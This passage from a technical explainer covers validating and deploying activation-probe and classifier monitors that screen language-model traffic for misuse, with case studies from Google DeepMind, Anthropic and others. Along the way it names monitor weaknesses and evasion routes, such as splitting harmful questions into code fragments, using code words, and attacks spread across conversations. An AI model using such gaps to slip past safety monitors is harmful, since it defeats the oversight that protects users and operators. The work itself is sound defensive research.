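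They also tried a signal the monitored model already produces, the probability it gives to each token it writes. With a budget of about 30%, this caught around half of the incorrect mathematics solutions, compared with more than 90% for the separate checker. Token probabilities are a much cruder signal than a trained probe, so the gap doesn't carry over to activation monitors. But it does show that calibration can't make up for a weak score, because a threshold that keeps false alarms within the limit will then miss most of the targets.

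Sadhuka and colleagues designed e-valuator to account for how evidence builds up over a long run, which a single fixed threshold does not do. After each step, the method estimates how many times more likely the scores so far would be in a failed run than in a successful one. If these ratios were exact, an alarm at a ratio of 20 would interrupt at most 5% of successful runs, however long they went on and however often the monitor checked. In practice, a classifier estimates the ratios from data. In tests by Schirmer and colleagues, this version exceeded its 5% and 10% limits on false alarms for one of the two models that solved mathematics problems. A second version, which calibrates on the highest ratio in each run, stayed within them. The simple thresholds raised alarms earlier, about halfway through an incorrect solution.

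All these guarantees limit false positives but don't set a minimum detection rate. Schirmer and colleagues show that an operator can instead calibrate on harmful sequences to cap the share of attacks that the monitor misses, but she then has to accept whatever false-positive rate results. She also needs a sample of attacks that resembles future ones, which is much harder to get than a sample of harmless traffic because attackers can change their methods in response to the monitor.

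## Validating a monitor before it controls anything

A certified threshold limits false alarms on traffic that resembles the calibration data, but it doesn't show that the flags are worth acting on. A program that flagged one message in 2,000 at random would meet a false-positive limit of 0.1%, yet almost every message it blocked would be harmless. Before flags trigger automatic action, the team behind a monitor needs to show that they are worth acting on, using data not used to train the probe or choose the threshold.

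| What the team must show | Test | Result that should stop enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| The label matches the harm | People who can't see the scores judge a sample of items by the harm that enforcement should prevent | They would not have acted on many of the "correct" flags |
| The probe has not learned topic or length | Remove the harm but keep the topic, phrasing and length, then do the reverse | Scores follow the topic, phrasing or length |
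| The monitor works on unfamiliar inputs | Run it at its frozen threshold on sources and formats absent from training | Too many false alarms or missed attacks on any kind of input it will control |
| It adds something to a text classifier | Compare the two at the same false-positive rate, with the same text visible to both | It catches no additional attacks and saves no cost or time |
| Errors don't concentrate on one group | Measure error rates by language, product and user group | The data can't rule out a rate above the limit for some group |

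The team has to set its limits before it sees the results. If the monitor fails a test, the team can still log its scores, or enforce only on the inputs where the monitor passed. These tests don't measure resistance to deliberate evasion, which needs separate adversarial testing.

### Whether the label matches the harm

The probe from McKenzie and colleagues detects high-stakes conversations. Even a perfect version would flag a parent's question about what to do after a child has swallowed bleach, and blocking the answer could hurt the child. A flag from this probe is therefore a good reason to send the conversation to a more careful reviewer, but not to block it.

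How a team produces its labels also affects how far it can trust the measured error rates. McKenzie and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the stakes of each conversation from 1 to 10, along with its confidence. They then dropped every conversation with a rating from 4 to 7 or a confidence below 8 from both the training and test data. This makes the labels more reliable but removes the conversations that people would disagree about. Live traffic includes those conversations, so the probe will probably make more mistakes there than in the tests.

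The researchers also warn that their probes may have learned GPT-4o's idea of high stakes instead of a broader one. To check, they had people label samples of the data. These labels agreed substantially with GPT-4o's, and sometimes people agreed with GPT-4o more than with each other. The labels are therefore fairly consistent, but that doesn't show whether anyone should act on them.

When the false-positive budget is very small, a few wrong labels can make a monitor appear to exceed it. Suppose 0.5% of the examples labeled harmless in a test set are actually attacks, and the monitor catches 70% of them. Those detections would be counted as false positives, adding 0.35 percentage points to the measured rate, more than three times a budget of 0.1%. Someone needs to read the flagged examples labeled harmless before the team trusts that rate.

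### Topic, phrasing and length

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, tested whether probes that separate malicious from harmless prompts rely on shortcuts. They trained each probe on one collection of harmful questions and one of ordinary instructions, and its accuracy on new examples from the same collections was nearly always above 98%. But a simple classifier that only counted words and short word sequences usually reached more than 95% on the same data, so a high score on this data does not require recognizing harm.

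Next, the researchers replaced the harmful part of each question and kept its grammar and length. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still classed 63% to 92% of these harmless questions as malicious. When GPT-4o reworded the same questions so that they no longer followed the phrasing of the harmful collections, the probes correctly accepted 83% to 100% of them. The probes also wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions that contained alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process.

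These training sets made shortcuts unusually easy to learn, because all the harmful questions came from one source and all the harmless ones from another. Including "hard negatives", harmless requests that look like attacks, can make shortcuts harder to learn, but the test is still necessary. McKenzie and colleagues filtered their examples for telltale words, then wrote a prompt about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors. Their probe still classed it as high-stakes until they removed the word "emergency".

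A team should separately check whether message length affects the monitor's scores, which it can do by adding harmless filler to both attacks and harmless messages. It should also measure how well length alone separates the two groups in its test set. If a classifier that only counts words has an AUROC of 0.90, a probe's AUROC of 0.95 is much weaker evidence that it detects attacks.

### Inputs unlike the training data

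Wang and colleagues also tested their probes on datasets not used in training. One probe on Llama-3.1-70B was 99.4% accurate on familiar data, but recognised only 0.5% of the harmful prompts in HarmBench, a standard test set. Because it still accepted 94.6% of unfamiliar harmless instructions, an operator who checked only for false alarms would have seen little sign of this failure.

Some of this collapse may come from the cut-off. If the probe gives lower scores to every prompt in a new collection, it could still rank attacks above harmless prompts but flag almost none of the attacks. A researcher could correct for this by lowering the cut-off, but an operator whose cut-off is frozen could not.

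Two studies from 2025 had more encouraging results with broader training data. McKenzie and colleagues trained their monitors only on synthetic examples. GPT-4o invented situations, then wrote messages about them in different tones, lengths and languages. They tested the monitors on six outside datasets, five of which contained natural data, including medical notes, mental health posts and chatbot conversations. The mean AUROC was above 0.91, about the same as that of language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters that they had fine-tuned for the task.

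The attention probe needs 2 × 8,192, or about 16,000, operations per token, while a classifier with 8 billion parameters needs about 16 billion. The probe therefore uses about one-millionth of the computation, provided the monitored model is already running and its activations require no extra computation.

The probe still missed more than half of the high-stakes cases at a false-positive rate of 1%. It detected far more at rates of 20% to 40%, so the researchers proposed it as a first filter. As few as 32 labelled conversations from the new setting improved the probe noticeably. A team can therefore improve a monitor that fails on unfamiliar inputs with little labelling, but it then needs fresh conversations for the next test.

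The other 2025 study, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic, compared probes with partly fine-tuned classifiers, which share most of their layers with the monitored model and retrain only the last few. Both were trained to detect prompts asking for help with biological weapons, using about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them harmless. Human testers had written about 2,500 of the roughly 6,500 harmful test prompts while trying to get past other classifiers.

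The comparison covered only false-positive rates between 0.1% and 10%, on a logarithmic scale, so the range from 0.1% to 1% counted as much as the range from 1% to 10%. This measure is far more relevant to enforcement than an ordinary AUROC.

| Method | Added computation, as a share of the monitored model's | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the average activation | 0.1% (illustrative) | Worse than the smallest separate classifier, which adds 0.6% |
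| Probe with a moving average of token scores | 0.1% (illustrative) | Between separate classifiers that add 2% and 9% |
| One retrained layer | 4.25% (illustrative) | Similar to a separate classifier that adds 25% |

Anthropic keeps its models' architecture confidential, so the three compute figures marked as illustrative are rough guides rather than measurements. Retraining more layers brought no clear improvement. The moving average weights each new token's score equally with the running average, then takes the highest value reached, so a short harmful passage can stand out in a long prompt. The human testers had not targeted these probes, which Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warn might do relatively worse under direct attack.

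Later systems drew on both studies. The 2026 paper *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes Anthropic's production classifier, which reads every layer. Google DeepMind adapted a pooling method from McKenzie and colleagues. It also tested Anthropic's moving average on much longer prompts and found serious problems with it.

### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

In January 2026, Kramár and colleagues published work on detecting prompts that ask Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with a cyberattack. This is difficult because security staff and students ask for very similar things, and many ordinary programming requests are fairly close too. The researchers trained their probes on activations from a layer halfway through the model, using about 3,200 examples. Nearly all of these were short, but the long harmless prompts in the test set averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

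Such long prompts can badly dilute an attention probe's average. Suppose the probe gives each token of a 100-token harmful passage about 148 times the weight of an ordinary token. The passage gets 94% of the total weight in a prompt of 1,000 tokens, but only 1.6% in a prompt of 900,000 tokens.

If a monitor judges a prompt by its highest token score, false alarms become more likely as prompts get longer. If each harmless token independently has a one-in-a-million chance of reaching the threshold, a harmless prompt of 1,000 tokens has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, and one of 900,000 tokens has a 59% chance.

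Kramár and colleagues tried three new kinds of pooling:

- MultiMax has several scoring vectors, called heads. Each head takes its highest score anywhere in the prompt, and the probe adds these up: Σ_h max_j (v_h·y_j). Here y_j is the activation of token j after a small neural network has transformed it, and v_h is the vector for head h.
- The rolling attention probe computes an attention-weighted average within each window of ten neighbouring tokens, Σα_j v_j / Σα_j, and takes the highest window.
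- AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs and keeps the best, generated about 2,500 designs. It arrived at pooling similar to MultiMax by itself.

The table compares the rolling attention probe, which the researchers selected for further experiments, with an older linear probe and with Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a separate classifier.

| Test set | Error | Linear probe, mean pooling | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
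|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short ordinary prompts | False alarms | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Short harmless security questions | False alarms | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Long harmless prompts | False alarms | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Harmless security conversations | False alarms | 8.2% | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| Short attacks | Misses | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Long attacks | Misses | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks spread over a conversation | Misses | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
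| Attacks with known jailbreaks | Misses | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks that a model had disguised | Misses | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The new pooling solved most of the problem with long prompts, but the selected probe missed twice as many attacks spread over a conversation as Gemini 2.5 Flash did, possibly in part because the training set contained only 41 such conversations. A team with these results could reasonably consider enforcement for single prompts and only logging for conversations.

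The moving-average probe missed 1.7% of the long attacks, but raised false alarms on 13.6% of long harmless prompts and 75% of harmless security conversations. This comparison may be unfair to the older linear designs. On twelve public data sets, the team's linear probes had a median AUROC of 0.81, while logistic regression, also a linear method, reached 0.94 in earlier work. The researchers attribute the gap to training settings tuned for larger probes. On the same data sets, where training and test examples came from the same distribution, an ordinary attention probe did about as well as the new designs.

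#### How uncertain the error rates are

The error rates above have no confidence intervals, and some of the test sets were small. Every published false-alarm rate for harmless security conversations is a multiple of 1/61, so the set probably contained 61 conversations, of which the selected probe flagged seven. If so, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is roughly 5% to 22%.

The researchers measured a different uncertainty, from the random starting point of training. They trained each probe design from 100 starting points and kept the version with the lowest validation error. In simulated repetitions of this procedure, the selected design beat each of two linear probes, an ordinary attention probe and MultiMax at least 99.6% of the time. It beat the AlphaEvolve design only 51% of the time, so it's unclear from the data which of the two is better.

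The researchers also chose their probe after seeing the test results. This is fine for research, but a team that did the same before using a probe for enforcement would need another test set.

Removing test prompts that overlap with the training data is a precaution worth copying. To build long attacks, the researchers put short harmful requests inside large amounts of computer code. Of the 2,147 resulting prompts, 1,711 contained a request that matched one in the training data. The researchers removed these and tested the probe on the remaining 436, because otherwise it could have done well just by memorizing requests.

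#### How the team chose the threshold

For each probe, Kramár and colleagues picked the threshold with the lowest weighted error on validation data. The weights were 50 for a false alarm on ordinary traffic, 5 for a missed attack and 2 for a false alarm on a harmless security question. They did not set a false-positive budget in advance or add a safety margin, so the threshold has no formal guarantee.

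The weights imply something about costs. Let a be the false-positive rate on ordinary traffic, m the share of attacks missed, π the base rate, B the cost of a wrongful block and L the loss from a missed attack. The expected cost per message is

(1 − π)aB + πmL

The researchers gave the false-alarm rate, a, ten times the weight of the miss rate, m. That is right if (1 − π)B = 10πL, where π is the fraction of messages that are attacks, B is the harm from a wrongful block, and L is the harm from a missed attack. A missed attack would have to be about 100 times as bad as a wrongful block if one message in 1,000 is an attack, and about 10,000 times as bad if one in 100,000 is. An operator who copies the weights without knowing her base rate is therefore guessing how bad a missed attack is relative to a wrongful block.

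The researchers first gave a missed attack a weight of 1, then raised it to 5 because the probes were missing too many attacks. For the selected design, the higher weight cut the share of short attacks missed from 16.7% to 8.6%, but raised the rate of false alarms on short ordinary prompts from 0.2% to 0.7%.

#### The cascade and the live system

The researchers also combined the selected probe with a language model. This cascade treats a prompt as harmless if the probe's score is below a lower threshold, flags it if the score is above an upper threshold, and sends it to the language model if the score is in between. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the second stage, the best cascade had a lower weighted error than Flash alone, at roughly one fiftieth of the cost. The paper gives the share of prompts sent to Flash as both 8% and about 3%, but in either case the cascade costs less than a tenth as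 much as Flash. The intervals are wide and mostly overlap, so the saving is much better established than the gain in accuracy.

In this arrangement, a very high probe score triggers a flag without a second check. If the flag leads to a block, the upper threshold needs the same validation as a probe used alone.

Kramár and colleagues note that they tested only prompts, not answers, and did not examine whether a monitor could interrupt an answer partway through. They also did not compare their designs with probes that read every layer, and they hesitate to recommend a single design because of the large error bars.

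Google has put misuse probes into public versions of Gemini, and the researchers report that these findings informed the deployment. They don't disclose the live threshold, the error rates on live traffic, the number of flags, or what happens to a user who is flagged. The rates in the table are therefore evidence about the method, but outsiders can't use them to estimate how often the deployed probes wrongly flag users.

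### What activations add to a text classifier

Easy test data can't give an operator who already runs a text classifier a reason to add a probe. In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026), activation monitors had an AUROC of at least 0.998 on ordinary test prompts, and the text classifier Llama Guard 3 had 1.000. The study therefore based its comparisons on prompts reworded so that harmful requests looked harmless and harmless ones looked harmful.

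It also compared the monitor with the model's own refusals, a baseline that operators often forget. On the reworded prompts, the typical model refused 4.5% of harmless requests and 32% of harmful ones. At the same false-alarm rate, the activation monitor Latent Guard caught only 23% of the harmful requests. It did worse than the refusals in 13 models and better in none. It might still have caught requests that the model answered, so an operator should count the attacks that the monitor catches and every existing safeguard misses.

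The result also depended on the amount of training data. With 500 examples of each class, the best activation monitor had an AUROC of 0.77 on the reworded prompts, compared with 0.80 for a classifier that used text embeddings (a separate model's numerical summaries of the text). With 2,000 examples of each class, a probe outperformed the embedding classifier by 0.11 on prompts with misleading framing, and it did so in all 15 models.

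The gain from adding activations also differs between tasks. In Gao's refusal test, the text-based monitor used word statistics and forecasts by a 14-billion-parameter model. Adding activations raised detection from 61% to 72% at the 5% budget, with a 95% interval of about 8 to 14 points for the gain. At the 10% budget, the gain was only 4 points. In the AgentDojo test of injected instructions, adding activations didn't help at either budget.

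A probe may beat a text classifier because the monitored model interprets text well. *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (2026) compared monitors trained on the activations that produced a model's behaviour with monitors trained on other runs of the same model, which shared visible features of the original transcript but not the exact computation. The monitors trained on other runs kept most of the performance, and using the original activations added a modest but consistent gain. This fits the information ceiling, since the monitors benefited mostly from the model's processing of visible text.

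A probe that catches no additional attacks at the same false-positive rate can still be worth using if it takes less compute or time. Gao measured no detectable delay from reading one layer for a single request, and a 0.067% delay for a batch of eight. A probe that neither catches more attacks nor saves compute or time should not move from observing to enforcing.

### Errors that fall on one group

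Suppose 97% of a service's harmless messages are in English, where the monitor's false-positive rate is 0.1%, and the other 3% are in a language where the rate is 2%. The overall rate is 0.157%, which may look acceptable. But the second language accounts for 38% of the false flags, and a harmless message in it is 20 times as likely to be blocked as one in English.

The operator can test this by measuring the false-positive rate for each group at the frozen threshold. Showing that the rate is below 1% with 95% confidence again takes at least 299 independent harmless messages in each language. A sample of 30 with no false alarms is too small, because the true rate could still be almost 10%. If a language has too few messages, the operator can collect more or leave that language out of enforcement until she has enough.

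She should measure missed attacks in the same way. A monitor trained on very little text in a language may flag almost nothing in it, which looks fair to that language's speakers but means the monitor misses attacks written in it.

Products can differ as much as languages, as the Slack tasks in Gao's AgentDojo test showed. Kramár and colleagues sensibly trained on harmless traffic from one Google product and tested on traffic from another. They also report errors by type of prompt, which revealed the high false-alarm rate on security questions. They don't break down their results by language or user group.

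When an operator tests many groups, some may pass by chance. If 20 languages all have a true rate exactly at the limit, on average one of them will pass a test at 95% confidence. To have 95% confidence in all 20 results together, the operator can require 99.75% for each. For a limit of 1%, this raises the minimum from 299 to 597 harmless messages per language.

### Testing the whole pipeline

Monitors in production rarely work alone, and a system can perform poorly even if each part performs well. In the earlier example with 10 million exchanges and 100 attacks a day, the probe raised 70 correct flags and about 10,000 false ones. Suppose a second stage keeps 95% of the correct flags and 1% of the false ones. About 66 correct flags and 100 false ones remain, so 40% are correct. At three minutes per flag, people could review these in a little over eight hours, compared with about 500 hours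 for all the probe's flags.

The 1% must be the second stage's error rate on harmless exchanges that the probe has already flagged. A team that tests each stage separately will usually have measured the error rate on ordinary harmless traffic instead. The two rates are equal only if the stages make their mistakes independently, and they might not. The probe's false flags are mostly harmless messages that look like attacks, such as a student's question about malware, and those are also the messages a language model is most likely to misclassify.

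Suppose the second stage flags 1% of all harmless exchanges, but 20% of the 10,000 that the probe wrongly flags each day. The pipeline then produces 2,000 false flags a day instead of 100, and only 3% of its flags are correct. The two stages' separate error rates are consistent with any number of false flags from 0 to 10,000, because the second stage flags 100,000 of the 10 million harmless exchanges, which could include all 10,000 of the probe's mistakes.

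The correlation coefficient doesn't give much warning either. If p₁ and p₂ are the two false-positive rates and p₁₂ is the share of harmless exchanges that both stages flag, the correlation between their false alarms is

φ = (p₁₂ − p₁p₂) / √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

With p₁ = 0.001, p₂ = 0.01 and p₁₂ = 0.0002, the correlation between the two monitors is only 0.06. Both monitors raise false flags together 20 times as often as they would if they were independent, even though most people would call a correlation that low nearly independent.

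The published evidence on correlation between stages' errors is fairly favourable. In the Anthropic study, adding a first stage that used little compute sometimes made the system slightly better than its strongest classifier alone, which Cunningham, Peng and colleagues attribute to uncorrelated errors. Their best two-stage systems used less than a tenth of the compute of the largest classifier, with no significant loss of performance. McKenzie and colleagues also found that combining a probe with a weaker language model could beat either alone. But these results come from particular test sets, and a correlation too small to matter there could still make a pipeline that handles 10 million harmless exchanges a day unworkable.

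Shared labels are one likely source of correlated errors. If the same language model labels the probe's training data and later acts as the second stage, both stages may make the same mistakes about what counts as an attack. A test set labeled by that model would hide these mistakes by counting them as correct. People should therefore label at least some of the test set.

The direct way to test a monitor is to run the complete pipeline on harmless traffic and count the flags that remain at the end. This takes a lot of data, but most of the work is automatic because reviewers only need to read a sample of what the probe flags. If the probe raises 10,000 false flags a day and the second stage keeps 3 from a sample of 300, the estimated rate is 1%, with a 95% interval of about 0.2% to 2.9%, or 20 to 290 false flags a day. If it keeps 20 from a sample of 2,000, the interval narrows to about 60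 to 155 a day.

Missed attacks need to be counted across both stages too. The second stage can't catch an attack that the probe didn't pass on, so this pipeline can't detect more than 70% of attacks even with a perfect second stage. A team that reports the second stage's 95% as the system's detection rate leaves out the 30 attacks a day that the probe missed.

The test should also cover the ordinary software around the classifiers. Suppose the second stage times out on 2% of the exchanges it receives, and the system is set to block those exchanges. This adds about 200 wrongful blocks a day to the 100 from classification errors, and no evaluation of either classifier would reveal it. If the system allowed those exchanges instead, it would miss one or two of the attacks that the probe had caught.

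Running several monitors side by side causes a related problem, because each one adds another chance of flagging a harmless item. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (2026), which tests fraud detection for software agents that spend money, gives the example of seven detectors, each with a false-positive budget of 10%. Together they send 47% of cases to review, close to the 52% that independent detectors would produce. The benchmark therefore fits the budget to the pipeline's combined score. An operator who runs separate probes for cyberattacks, weapons and fraud should do the same, since a false positive from any of them can block a user's answer.

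## Shadow deployment

Every test in the previous section uses data collected in advance. In a shadow deployment, the team runs the finished monitor on live traffic and logs the actions it would have taken, without taking them. For example, users still receive answers that the monitor would have blocked.

### Replay, canary releases and A/B tests

| Method | Traffic | Whom a flag affects | What the team can learn |
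|---|---|---|---|
| Offline replay | Stored exchanges | Nobody | How many versions of the monitor compare on the same data |
| Shadow deployment | Live exchanges | Nobody | How often the monitor flags current traffic, and whether it keeps up |
| Canary release | A small share of live exchanges | Users in that share | How users react, and whether blocking works |
| A/B test | Live exchanges, with users split at random | Users in one group | How much difference blocking makes on average |

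*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook on systems that learn from rewards, puts shadow mode after offline tests and replay, and before a limited canary release. Full deployment follows only once the team has tested its monitoring and its procedure for switching the new system off.

Replay is easy to repeat, but recorded exchanges can't include attacks invented after they were recorded. Replay on a research machine also doesn't test the live software, so it wouldn't reveal, for example, that a server was passing activations from the wrong layer to the probe.

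A canary release limits the damage from a bad monitor. If a monitor flags 0.1% of 10 million daily exchanges, enforcing it on 1% of traffic blocks about 100 exchanges a day instead of 10,000. The team can run the canary in whichever region or product is easiest to watch, but an A/B test needs random assignment, since otherwise the two groups might differ for reasons unrelated to the blocking.

### Running a monitor without acting on it

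A shadow run has seven steps:

1. Freeze the monitor. The team fixes the probe, the threshold, the pooling method and the version of the monitored model, and writes down its criteria for promotion.
2. Score live traffic. In a cascade, the second stage has to run too, because the probe's flags alone don't show which answers the pipeline would have blocked.
3. Log the decision that would have followed, along with the score, the token at which a block would have come and the time the scoring took.
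4. Keep the log away from the serving path. No software that answers users or restricts accounts may read it.
5. Label a sample. Reviewers who can't see the scores judge random flagged and unflagged exchanges.
6. Compare the results with the criteria.
7. Promote, revise or reject the monitor. A revised monitor needs a new shadow run, because the team has already used the first one to improve it.

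The payment company PayPal uses the separation in step 4 in its gateway for language-model traffic. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues, 2026) describes the gateway's rules, which cover which models employees may use and how much they may spend and don't involve activation probes. Each pilot of new rules can be set to off, shadow or authoritative. A separate metrics service receives a copy of each exchange and can't delay the original. If this service fails, traffic continues as normal, but if the access-control service fails, the gateway rejects requests. A team that promotes a monitor must also choose whether traffic continues when the monitor fails, since an outage that lost only a few log entries during the shadow run could now block every user.

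PayPal's employees can see how much of a budget they have used even while the limit is in shadow mode. This is fair to them, but those who see they are close to the limit may use less, so the shadow run may not show how they would otherwise have behaved. A misuse monitor's shadow flags should stay hidden, because attackers could use them to find out what the monitor misses.

The number of flags logged in shadow deployment may overstate how many times the monitor would block if it were enforcing. Suppose a student asks ten questions about malware in one conversation and the monitor flags all ten. If the first flag had blocked her, she might have given up or changed the subject, so the ten flags could correspond to anything from one to ten real blocks. The team should therefore also count the conversations with at least one flag. An advantage of shadow deployment is that reviewers can read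 the whole answer that a block would have cut short and see whether it became harmful.

### Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic ran a probe-based monitor in shadow deployment on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The monitor is meant to stop the model from helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

It grew out of an earlier system. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes that system, in which one language model checked the user's input and another checked the answer. Testers later found two ways around it. They could split a harmful question into harmless-looking pieces, such as functions in a large program, or tell the model to answer in code words, such as "food flavorings" for chemicals, which look harmless to a classifier that reads only the answer.

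Cunningham and colleagues therefore built an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the input. It needed 50% more compute than the earlier pair of classifiers. To reduce the compute, they put a smaller language model in front of it in a cascade. In the final system, they replaced the smaller model with a linear probe on all layers.

#### Training a probe to judge unfinished answers

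The probe has to score every token, but the training labels apply to whole exchanges. An exchange labelled harmful may open with several harmless sentences. If training penalised the probe for giving those sentences low scores, the probe would learn to give harmless openings high scores.

Cunningham and colleagues made two changes to ordinary training. First, they averaged the probe's scores s over the latest 16 tokens, so that a single odd token couldn't cause a flag:

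z_t = (s_t + s_{t−1} + … + s_{t−15}) / 16

Second, they weighted the error at each position by how suspicious the probe was there:

w_t = exp(z_t/τ) / Σ_k exp(z_k/τ)

The total loss is Σ_t w_t · BCE(y, σ(z_t)), where y is the label of the exchange and σ converts the score z_t to a number between 0 and 1. BCE is binary cross-entropy, a standard penalty that grows as that number moves away from the label. The constant τ sets how much more weight w_t gives to high scores, and the researchers used τ = 1.

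Suppose an exchange has three positions with averaged scores of −2, −2 and 2. Their weights are about 0.02, 0.02 and 0.96. If the exchange is harmful, the loss is 0.20, compared with 1.46 if all positions counted equally, so the probe can score the opening low with little penalty. If the exchange is harmless, the loss is 2.06 instead of 0.79, because nearly all the weight falls on the false alarm. This weighting suits a streaming monitor, where one flag stops the rest of the answer.

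In live use, the probe uses an exponential moving average instead of a 16-token window, because the average requires storing only one number between tokens.

In an offline test on about 7,000 exchanges from human testers, the probe let through about 1.4% of attacks, almost matching a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. The researchers set both to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations. However, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the classifier did. The test cut exchanges off at 20,000 tokens, so it provides no evidence about the very long prompts on which Google DeepMind found problems with moving averages.

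#### Two stages and their cost

The probe reads every exchange. If its score exceeds a threshold, the exchange goes to a classifier fine-tuned from Haiku 4.5, and the system combines their scores before converting them to the 0–1 scale:

z_final = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier

The second stage is therefore not an independent check on the probe. If the final threshold is 0 and the probe gives a harmless exchange a score of 2, the classifier has to score the exchange below about −2.4 to clear it. Averaging the two scores still worked better in the offline test than using either alone, and the probe's predictions were less correlated with the classifier's than a second text classifier's were.

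| System | Compute (earlier system = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 red-teaming queries | Refusals on production traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The probe lowers the cost in two ways. In the text cascade, the smaller model read all traffic and accounted for about 77% of the cost. The probe reduces that part to almost nothing, which lowers the total from 27.8% of the earlier monitor's cost to about 6.4%. The share of traffic that reaches the expensive classifier also fell, from about 10% to 5.5%, which lowers the total to 3.5%. This figure is a share of the earlier monitor's cost, not of the cost of running the guarded model. *Next generation constitutional classifiers*,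 Anthropic's summary for general readers, puts the added cost at roughly 1% for traffic to Claude Opus 4.0.

#### Comparing 0.05% with 0.38%

In the shadow run, the system flagged 0.05% of queries. Cunningham and colleagues contrast this with 0.38% for the earlier system, and Anthropic calls it an 87% drop. The two figures count different things:

| | 0.38% | 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| What it counts | Additional refusals compared with the unguarded model | Queries that the monitor flagged |
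| Counted against | 5,000 sampled conversations | Live queries |
| Guarded model | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Topic | Chemical weapons | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons |

Counting flagged queries instead of flagged conversations could explain the whole drop. If a conversation contains eight queries and each has an independent 0.05% chance of being flagged, about 0.4% of conversations contain at least one flag. Real flags probably cluster in a few conversations, which would make that percentage lower.

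The change of topic could instead mean that the improvement is larger than 87%. When Sharma and colleagues applied the same methods to all four kinds of weapon, the false-positive rate on production traffic was about 1.74%. The new system also covers all four but flags only 0.05% of queries. There is no reliable way to correct for both differences.

The researchers' own version of the earlier design is a closer comparison. It refused 0.073% of production traffic, so the drop to 0.050% is about a third. The two systems without probes had lower refusal rates still, 0.038% and 0.036%, so the probe's clearest benefit is the saving in compute. The systems guarded different models. In the paper's text, the 0.05% comes from the month-long shadow run, but according to a chart caption, the refusal rates come from the first week after deployment.

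Anthropic also describes the 0.05% as a refusal rate on harmless queries, but the figure in the paper is a share of all traffic. If harmful queries are rare, 0.05% is still close to an upper limit on the false-positive rate, because the monitor can't wrongly flag more queries than it flags in total. But the paper gives no labels for the flagged queries, so it doesn't show how many flags were correct. In a service with 10 million exchanges a day, 100 of them attacks, a 0.05% flag rate would produce 5,000 flags a day, of which at most 100 (2%) could be correct.

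#### What came from red-teaming

The shadow run measured the compute used, the flag rate, and the share of traffic sent to the second stage. The evidence that the system stops attacks comes from a separate exercise, in which Anthropic offered rewards of up to $35,000 for breaking it. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on about 198,000 attempts and found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find. A vulnerability counted as high-risk if the attack got answers to more than five of eight target questions, each with at least half the detail that an unguarded model gives. No attack got answers to all eight questions at that level of detail.

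The probe cascade's vulnerability rate is the lowest in the table, but it is based on a single discovery. If the probe cascade were as vulnerable as the text cascade, testers would find at most one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts about 48% of the time. At the earlier system's rate, the chance would be about 12%. The exercise is good evidence that the system is hard to break, but weaker evidence that it is harder to break than the systems before it.

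### Twenty-six days without a flag

A monitor that rarely fires is harder to assess. Wu (2026), in *Mechanizing the User's Eye*, describes an automated observer deployed in a system of language-model agents that produces daily digests and analyses. The observer reads the agents' outputs, not their activations, and looks for cases where the system turns an internal error into fluent, false text. In one earlier incident, agents had read error pages and written an analysis of a nonexistent "platform crisis".

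Five fixed rules check each text. When a rule flags a text, a language model reads it and must quote the evidence for its verdict word for word. The software discards any quotation it can't find in the text. In offline tests, the rules caught all six known examples and flagged none of the four good texts, but they missed all four examples of new kinds of failure.

Wu wrote down three criteria before reading the shadow data:

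- No systematic false alarm remains unfixed.
- The observer has either caught at least one real failure or produced no flags at all.
- Days without a flag cost almost no calls to the language model.

On the first day in production, one rule wrongly flagged a repeated star rating as filler text. About ten sources used this format, so the false alarm would have recurred every day. Wu fixed the rule that day, before the registered observation period began. The observer then ran for 26 days without a flag, met the criteria and moved to enforcing mode, where a flag lowers a quality score and alerts a person.

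The formula for the minimum number of harmless calibration units also works for clean days. If q is the probability of a false alarm on any one day and days are independent, the highest q consistent with 26 clean days at 95% confidence comes from

(1 − q)^26 = 0.05, so q ≈ 0.11

The observer could therefore still have an 11% chance of a false alarm each day, or about one every nine days. The real uncertainty is probably greater, because the same sources produce similar texts every day, so the days are not fully independent.

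The quiet period is even weaker evidence about detection. Wu points out that the live data can't show whether there was nothing to catch or the observer was unable to catch it. The second criterion allowed promotion anyway. This is reasonable when a false alarm takes only a few minutes of a person's time, but a company shouldn't treat it as a reason to remove another safeguard. The observer again raised no flags in the first 12 observed days of enforcing mode, so Wu reported the share of correct flags as undefined instead of 100%.

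The most useful findings came from checking the software before switching from observing to enforcing. The program that started the observer never loaded the file containing the enforcing-mode setting, so turning enforcement on would have had no effect. Automated tests had also been writing about three invented results a day to the real log for around two months. The checks missed a third fault, and on the first day of enforcing mode the reports wrongly stated that flags affected the quality score. This evidence comes from one small system, whose builder also judged the results.

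### What the log can estimate
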